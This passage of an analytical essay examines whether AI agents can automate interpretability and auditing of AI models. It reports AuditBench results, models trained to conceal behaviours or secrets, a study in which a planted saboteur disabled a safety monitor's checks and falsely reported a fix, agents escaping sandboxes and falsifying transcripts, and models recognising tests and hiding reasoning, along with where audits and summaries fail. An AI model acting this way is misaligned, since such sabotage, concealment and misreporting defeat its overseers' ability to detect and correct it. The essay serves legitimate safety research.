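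A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic also used it on Claude 4, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a "spiritual bliss" state that some conversations drifted into. The agent worked by talking to the models, so its success is evidence for automated auditing but not for interpretability.

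### Fifty-six models with something to hide

The handful of existing test models were too few to show which tools help, and Anthropic blamed the slow progress on the lack of a standard test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built *AuditBench* to provide one. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, again in two ways, one more effective than the other, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

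The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each subject 16 times with each set of tools and wrote down ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous compared with a real audit, where a developer would have to investigate every guess.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
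|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, which the agent operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the subject's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

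The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran the subject on all of them and returned the results. The three prompting methods were nearly useless when the agent operated them itself, but they were the best tools in the study when the helper did this work. This supports the labour claim, although the labour here is writing prompts.

Tools that read or changed the subject's internals did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the better tools and beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

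A few clear successes don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. When this model had been trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two assisted prompting methods. Another model praised Anthropic's researchers and nobody else. None of the tools for reading internals helped the agent find this, but having the model write the user's messages revealed it, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

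### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately by judging whether its output was informative about the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this test often didn't help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, the success rates of the earlier activation readers may not predict how well audits will go.

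In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the subject continue raw text, it never did. In other runs, a tool misled the agent. Steering the subject towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the subject only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

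The agents also misread good evidence. One model grew more excitable over the course of a conversation, and Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents took it for sycophancy. Checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is fairly easy, but thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder, and a list of accurate feature labels doesn't do that for the auditor. By contrast, the agents that explained circuits tested their hypotheses poorly but started with reasonable ones, probably because a known circuit leaves far less to guess.

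A more capable auditor might close much of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. But they ran the main comparison with only one auditor, so they can't say how fast success would rise with the auditor's ability, which is the most important missing result for the bootstrapping argument.

### Models that keep a secret

In a narrower kind of audit, the auditor looks for one fact that the subject model knows but won't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of models that keep secrets. One has a secret word, another follows encoded instructions, and the third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. The first two were later used to test activation oracles.

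To use a secret, a model has to represent it somewhere, so its activations ought to reveal it. The researchers picked out the most informative sparse autoencoder features with a formula borrowed from search engines:

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / how often the feature is active)

Suppose a feature for female names has an average activation of 2 and is active on one token in 1,000, while a punctuation feature has an average activation of 5 and is active on half of all tokens. The names feature scores 2 × 6.9, or about 14, and the punctuation feature scores 5 × 0.69, or about 3.5. The auditor would see the names feature first, despite its weaker activation. In some hand-picked examples, signals of this kind pointed clearly to female gender while the model wrote that it had no information about the user.

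Methods that read the subject's internals consistently helped the auditor guess the secret, but questioning the subject worked better. In every setting, the best methods included one in which the auditor writes the opening words of the subject's reply and lets the subject continue. A model that refuses to tell a secret may therefore still reveal it in text, in which case the auditor doesn't need to read its activations.

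Cywiński and colleagues always used an auditor smaller than the subject. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma audited a 9-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama audited a 70-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging for the later steps of a bootstrapping chain, where a weaker model explains a stronger one, but the auditors had a lot of help. The researchers told them what kind of secret to look for and used other procedures to extract the evidence. When the secret was gender, a blind guess would be right half the time.

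The small Llama was chosen as the auditor partly because it couldn't decode the hidden instruction by itself. A stronger auditor would have read the instruction straight from the prompt and scored better without learning anything about the subject model. Researchers comparing weak and strong auditors would have to rule out such shortcuts before crediting the strong one with better interpretation.

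### Three saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude models to help build later Claude models, so a model that sabotaged this work could damage its successors. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether the company's usual audit would catch such a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled all the monitor's checks for misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

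Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models as sabotaging or benign, and he got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three sabotaging models and below 50% for each of the two benign ones.

Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts. If 2,000 transcripts average 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour, five blatant cases that score 10 instead of 2 raise the average by only 5 × 8 / 2,000 = 0.02. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

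The test was unusually noisy because the benign versions misbehaved more than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released. The automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if Treutlein and colleagues had compared them with that model. But the saboteurs made no effort to hide, and the automated summary still missed two of them. This may be simple to fix with a summariser that reports the worst cases as well as the average. As run, the audit depended on a person, and nobody tried a stronger auditing model in Bowman's place.

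The audit also relied on behaviour alone, so it can't tell us whether interpretability would have found the saboteurs sooner.

### How realistic is a planted behaviour?

Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that training a model on a few thousand examples of one habit changes a small, readable part of its internals. A habit that emerged gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely and be harder to find. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in two of their models by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

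In *AuditBench*, auditors' success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall, continuing raw text, reached 86.6% on the easiest type. It isn't surprising that asking those models to continue a document brought out their behaviour, since they had learned it from documents, but a habit that arose by accident would not have been learned from such documents.

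The *AuditBench* figures may also understate how often interpreters would find natural behaviour, because its models were trained specifically not to confess, while ordinary training may leave a model with a bad habit and no tendency to hide it. The figures could therefore be too high or too low, and I know of no study that shows which.

The benchmark also includes only models that have a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

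Researchers have found plenty of misbehaviour that nobody planted, mostly by watching what models do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of failure in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These cases are more realistic than planted ones, but researchers can't use them to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many similar failures the tests missed.

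### Audits of leading models in 2026

Interpretability has contributed more to some real audits than the benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview documents the model's abilities and risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that card, reports that features related to avoiding suspicion were active during the model's destructive or deceptive actions, even where its written reasoning left its awareness ambiguous.

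The conclusion in the notes that the model was internally aware of its deception goes a little far, since an active feature with a suitable label is only suggestive evidence. The experiments that changed activations are better evidence. When researchers amplified patterns for calm, positive emotions, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Amplifying patterns for frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Few people would have predicted that calm would make the model more destructive. But the researchers were explaining a kind of behaviour they already knew about, which is easier than discovering it.

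Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos 5 shows how much an auditor can learn without looking at a model's internals. During a cybersecurity exercise, the model attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the situation more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Its stated belief therefore can't fully explain what it did. Anthropic adds that the model was trying to solve the exercise throughout.

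In a more serious incident in July 2026, investigators apparently didn't read the models' internals. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), people from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

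Henry searched METR's 91 pages and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. An explainer that read activations would have been useful because it doesn't depend on the agents' own account. However, it needs access to the model or to saved activations.

### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

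Audits like these inform a company's overall estimate of risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs. Anthropic argues, in part, that its alignment assessment would have found such misalignment. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

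Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts most of the conclusions about current models but doubts much of the reasoning. A model could misbehave only in a particular context, such as when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and an audit would then miss the behaviour it was looking for. He also points to a failure of ordinary monitoring, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and the company noticed only when it looked back after the events at OpenAI. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment, and Claude shared his concern that a developer who knows what the tests measure may end up training models to pass them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that the industry as a whole has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

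In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, the main disagreement was also about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not audit the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did not.

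A short calculation shows why sensitivity matters so much. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and d the chance that the audit finds it if it is there. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, and success rates from *AuditBench* standing in for d, the results are:

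| Success rate used for d | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22.2% (hardest models, average tool) | 8.0% |
| 58.0% (all models, best tool) | 4.5% |
| 86.6% (easiest models, best tool) | 1.5% |

On the hardest models, an audit that finds nothing barely changes the starting estimate. Nobody knows which row is closest to a real audit of a leading model, or whether all three are too optimistic.

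Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The first reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so the argument will have to rely more on the audits than it does now.

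## Does the capacity to interpret keep pace with the models?

Audits and interpretability will have to work on larger and more capable models than researchers have studied so far. The direct test of whether interpretation can keep up would be to have each year's best model explain that year's best model, then compare the scores across years. Nobody has done this yet, but researchers have measured what labels cost, how many of a network's neurons are in use at once, and how quickly AI research agents are improving.

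### The cost of labels and connections

Suppose a network has ten million neurons, about seven times as many as Google's largest Gemma 3 model. At the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid in 2024, labelling all of them would cost $460,000. EleutherAI's cheapest estimate for sparse autoencoder features is less than a tenth of a cent each, or about $9,000 for ten million. Agents that run experiments cost more. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues' three commercial agents cost between 21 and 91 cents for each part of a circuit, or between $2 million and $9 million for ten million parts. A large AI company could afford any of these.

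Explaining circuits also requires knowing how neurons affect one another. A network of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs. Explaining them all would cost $2.3 trillion at 4.6 cents per pair, and $43 billion even at EleutherAI's price. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the cost of labeling them but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The actual cost should be far lower, because most pairs of neurons interact only weakly. Researchers can measure the strength of connections with ordinary arithmetic and ask a language model about only the strong ones. If each neuron had 100 connections worth explaining, explaining all one billion at 4.6 cents each would cost $46 million. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, which makes a manageable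 number of connections more plausible. But if the number of important connections per neuron rises with model size, cheaper labels won't offset the increase.

People could not do this work at the same scale. Choi and colleagues' expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so ten million neurons would take one person about 300 working years. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Three hundred researchers working on nothing else would need about a year to label one model of that size.

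### Larger models use more neurons at once

The work needed to label a network's neurons depends on how many it has, but explaining what the network does with a particular token involves only the neurons that matter for that token. In November 2026, inneratom-ai counted these in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The group kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer, set the rest to zero, and found how many a model needed to keep its prediction error from rising more than 2.9%.

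Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, in which every neuron processes every token:

| Family | Number of weights | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
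|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons needed for one token grew more slowly than the number of weights. This is mildly encouraging for the bootstrapping argument if explaining a token means describing the neurons involved. The number of pairs those neurons form is less encouraging. In Gemma 3, it rose from about 98 million in the smallest model to 41 billion in the largest, growing roughly 420 times while the number of weights grew 100 times.

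Part of the rise could come from how the group set its limit. Larger models make smaller prediction errors, so a limit of 2.9% of the error is stricter for them. The study also stops at 35 billion weights, and the largest open models have about 80 times as many. In a pair of mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family, the larger one needed more neurons mostly because it has more layers.

Having more neurons in a model doesn't necessarily make each one harder to explain. Cammarata thinks most neurons are legible even in models with trillions of weights. If so, explaining a larger model would take longer, but no single neuron would be harder to explain. The difficulty also depends on the text the model is given. testingthewaters wants researchers to test explanations on jailbreaks, gibberish and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should also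 predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

### Does a smarter model need a smarter explainer?

Some people argue that a smarter mind uses more sophisticated methods, so analysing it takes proportionally more intelligence. They compare this to arguing with someone who has little practice at debate and hears "if A, then B" as "A and B". That person understands each piece but misses the argument that connects them.

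Others reply that an explainer only has to be good enough to explain one step at a time. In a network where every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below, a neuron in the 32nd layer depends on up to 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and nobody could describe it from scratch. But an explainer that already has correct descriptions of the 31st layer only needs to work out how two of those neurons combine, which is no harder than the same task in the first layer. A larger network has more steps to explain, but each one may be no harder than in a smaller network.

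This reply is partly right, but it depends on the earlier descriptions being correct. If each description has a 99% chance of being right when the one below it is right, a chain of 32 has about a 72% chance (0.99³²) of being entirely right. Researchers can limit these errors by testing descriptions against the network at every layer. Real neurons also combine thousands of inputs instead of two. A verdict such as "no hidden goal" depends on the whole calculation, and someone can follow every step of a long calculation without seeing what it achieves, just as a student can check each line of a proof and still not know why it works.

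The evidence so far is mixed, and it concerns labels. OpenAI found in 2023 that labels scored lower for larger subject models, which supports the first view. But Transluce's small trained Llama labelled a model of its own size better than the commercial model that taught it did, so at least for labels, the explainer doesn't need to be much more capable than its subject. The first view is most likely to be right about messy knowledge with no short explanation, which Christiano and colleagues worried about in their 2021 counterexample about gradient descent.

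### How quickly research agents are improving

There is no long-running measure of how good models are at interpretability, but there are several of how good they are at AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

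| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. So unless researchers had started giving them easier work, the length of task they could finish at a given success rate roughly doubled, or more, in seven months.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Scoring labels and repeating a patching experiment at every layer are fairly routine, like monitoring. Writing new code to intervene inside a network is more like writing the code that runs finished models, and many of Khan and colleagues' agents failed at it.

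Agents do much less of the planning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers handed to agents, and that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An auditor has to decide what to look for, which resembles planning. The agents in *AuditBench* often failed at this even when their tools gave them good evidence.

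These numbers are well short of the 99% of alignment tasks that Jan Leike hoped to automate. If agents finish 46% of tasks and people have to do the other 54% unaided, total output can at most roughly double (1/0.54 ≈ 1.9). Half-finished work from agents may also save people some time, so the true limit is probably higher. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and agents might do worse on the rest.

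*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), is closer to the work of explaining a circuit. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend lasted a year, efficiency would grow 16-fold, far more than the increase in neurons needed per token between neighbouring sizes of Gemma or Qwen. This is the most encouraging of the measurements, because earlier interpretability agents were weak at choosing experiments. The result may not transfer completely to interpretability, because measuring efficiency requires a way to score the results, and interpreters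 often lack one.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI set models a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task. In interpretability, the equivalent would be inventing something like the sparse autoencoder, or finding the better unit of analysis that Leike thought might be missing. If interpretability is short of ideas more than labour, Epoch AI's result matters more than the other two.

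The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could tell because it knew how well the human method worked. A developer reading an agent's account of a new model's internals would have no such reference for comparison, so this failure is directly relevant to the trust claim.

### When might AI automate interpretability research?

A 2025 forecast predicts, with 66% confidence, that AI will automate open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new approaches, between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that this requires a model that can do tasks that would take a person 40 to 1,000 hours. It also assumes, based on METR's measurements, that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days.

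OpenAI's October figures provide a rough check. Its agents finished nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, so suppose that models can now do three-hour tasks about half the time. Reaching 40 hours takes log₂(40/3), or 3.7, doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours takes 8.4. The dates would then be:

| Length of task needed | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every 250 days |
|---|---|---|
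| 40 hours | October 2027 | May 2029 |
| 1,000 hours | January 2029 | July 2032 |

Most of these dates fall within the forecast's range. OpenAI's figures imply a doubling in seven months, which is also within the assumed rate. But if a model succeeds at a task half the time, that doesn't necessarily mean it can replace a researcher, and a long coding task may require less originality than developing a new theory of how networks work.

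The forecast also depends on being able to grade new methods automatically. One AI would invent interpretability methods while working on practice tasks, and a second AI would use those methods on tasks the first had never seen. The inventor would earn a reward if its methods made the second AI more accurate or reduced the computation it needed. A typical task would be to predict how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, which a computer can check by brute force. About 25 tasks might be enough. A language model couldn't do the grading, because the inventor would learn to exploit its biases.

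That last restriction rules out some of the most important questions. Nobody has a procedure for checking whether a model is scheming, so the AI couldn't practise detecting it directly. The AI might find structures on the practice tasks that also reveal scheming, but a long-term goal could play out over much longer stretches of text than any it had practised on.

Even if the training worked, the forecast gives only a 5% chance that the new methods would translate a network completely into concepts that people have. It gives a 35% chance of a general account that explains most of the network's performance, a 25% chance of a collection of separate tools that predict well but teach people little, and a 15% chance that methods that don't look inside the network would do better. The remaining 20% covers everything else. These are rough guesses, but they show that automating the research is different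 from understanding the models. A person could accept the dates and still expect little understanding to result.

### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the situation in 2025 as a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wanted developers to be able to give a model the equivalent of a brain scan, one highly likely to reveal problems such as deception or a desire for power. He would bet strongly on this being possible within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would reach his goal three to nine years after such AI arrived.

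Amodei pointed out that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes some problems easier to diagnose. Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal looks difficult to reach on time, because in October 2026 METR's reviewers weren't confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher than the company had reported.

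Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei estimated in his essay that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case about 3% or less had been found. Labelling a billion features would cost less than $1 million at EleutherAI's cheapest price. Finding them was the harder problem, and a better labeller doesn't help with features that the autoencoder missed.

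Amodei reported that Anthropic was already using AI to label features and was trying to automate the search for circuits, which he expected to number in the millions. His main proposals, however, were meant to add researchers or gain time. He asked rival companies and academics to put more people on the problem, and argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

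### Why two leading teams changed course

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up aiming for complete reverse engineering. They wrote that this goal still felt far out of reach, and that the field's practical successes had come from partial understanding. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. In hindsight, they didn't know what a better score meant. They learned much more by trying the features on practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

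The team now chooses tasks that give a clear result and bear on a real safety problem. It treats work at Anthropic as an example to follow. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted the activation pattern for recognising a test, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The researchers had made the tests informative again without understanding most of the model. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

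One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries rarely come from people who insist on knowing the use of their work in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin doing so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. The DeepMind researchers didn't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering would succeed with more time and investment. According to the bootstrapping argument, AI agents could supply that investment, and the researchers' decision would look different if agents reduced the time and investment needed a hundredfold.

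Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long worked mainly towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think at a higher level than individual mechanisms.

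Part of the reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants tools that monitor activations directly. The team also has more incidents to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts by models to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

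So the need for interpretation can grow even if networks become no harder to explain. Suppose one model writes down its plan to disable a monitor, and its successor makes the same plan without writing it down. Someone with no interpretability training could catch the first model by reading its text, but catching the second requires finding the plan in its activations, with tools that still produce false details.

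The two teams' decisions are better evidence about whether agents can already do most of the work of reverse engineering a network than about whether complete reverse engineering is possible. If agents could do that much, a company with plenty of computing power would have less need to choose between reverse engineering and urgent safety problems. Neither decision shows that complete reverse engineering is impossible, and Goodfire published its more optimistic work on neurons only weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

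### The newest model

The newest model will have no stronger model to explain it, however good explainers become. With faster progress, a stronger model arrives sooner, but developers also start using the newest model to build its successor sooner. A copy of the newest model trained to read its activations may do so well, but it could share whatever fault people are looking for.

Interpretation also takes time. If explaining a model takes T months and a new model appears every L months, T/L models lack a finished explanation at any moment. With T at nine months and L at three, people would always have three unexplained models, including the one they rely on most. Ten times as much AI labour would reduce the backlog only if the work could be divided. Labelling neurons is easy to divide, but a circuit investigation is a series of experiments, each of which may depend on the result of the last.

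Developers can save work by reusing old explanations when a new model is a further-trained version of an old one. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar enough activations that one model could explain the other nearly as well as it could explain itself. The reused explanations would be least reliable for whatever the new model learned in the further training, which is also what developers most need to examine.

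### What people have time to read

If each of ten million neurons had a ten-word label, the full list would contain 100 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than three working years to read it. Reading a 20-word description of each of a billion connections would take nearly 700 working years. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders write longer explanations, up to about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining one activation at every position in a 10,000-token transcript could produce five million tokens, or about 250 hours of reading.

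Better explainers make it harder for people to keep up, because they produce more explanations while people read no faster. Other AI research already faces this pressure. According to Fortune, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record high in August 2026, and the company stressed that people still judge which results to pursue. More experiments therefore give those people more results to judge.

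A model could summarise the explanations, but it would have to decide what to keep when reducing 100 million words to a 10,000-word report. It can leave out what matters most, as Petri's summaries did with two of Anthropic's three saboteurs. People would have to trust the summariser to keep the important exceptions, even if they had good evidence that every label was correct.

People can also examine only the parts of a model that bear on their question. A developer who wants to know why a model deleted a file doesn't need labels for the neurons that handle French grammar, and could follow a few dozen connections back from the decision. This works well for investigating a known incident, but less well for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because nobody knows in advance which connections to follow.

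Some explanations will also involve concepts that no person has yet, and people will have to learn these concepts before they can judge the explanations. A researcher who mastered one a week would learn about 50 in a year, and an AI developer might release several new models in that time.

People could avoid much of the reading if a computer used the explanations directly, as ARC hopes to do. Similarly, a developer would be able to use one of the separate prediction tools in the 2025 forecast to estimate how likely a model is to obey a jailbreak, and act on that estimate without learning how the model works.
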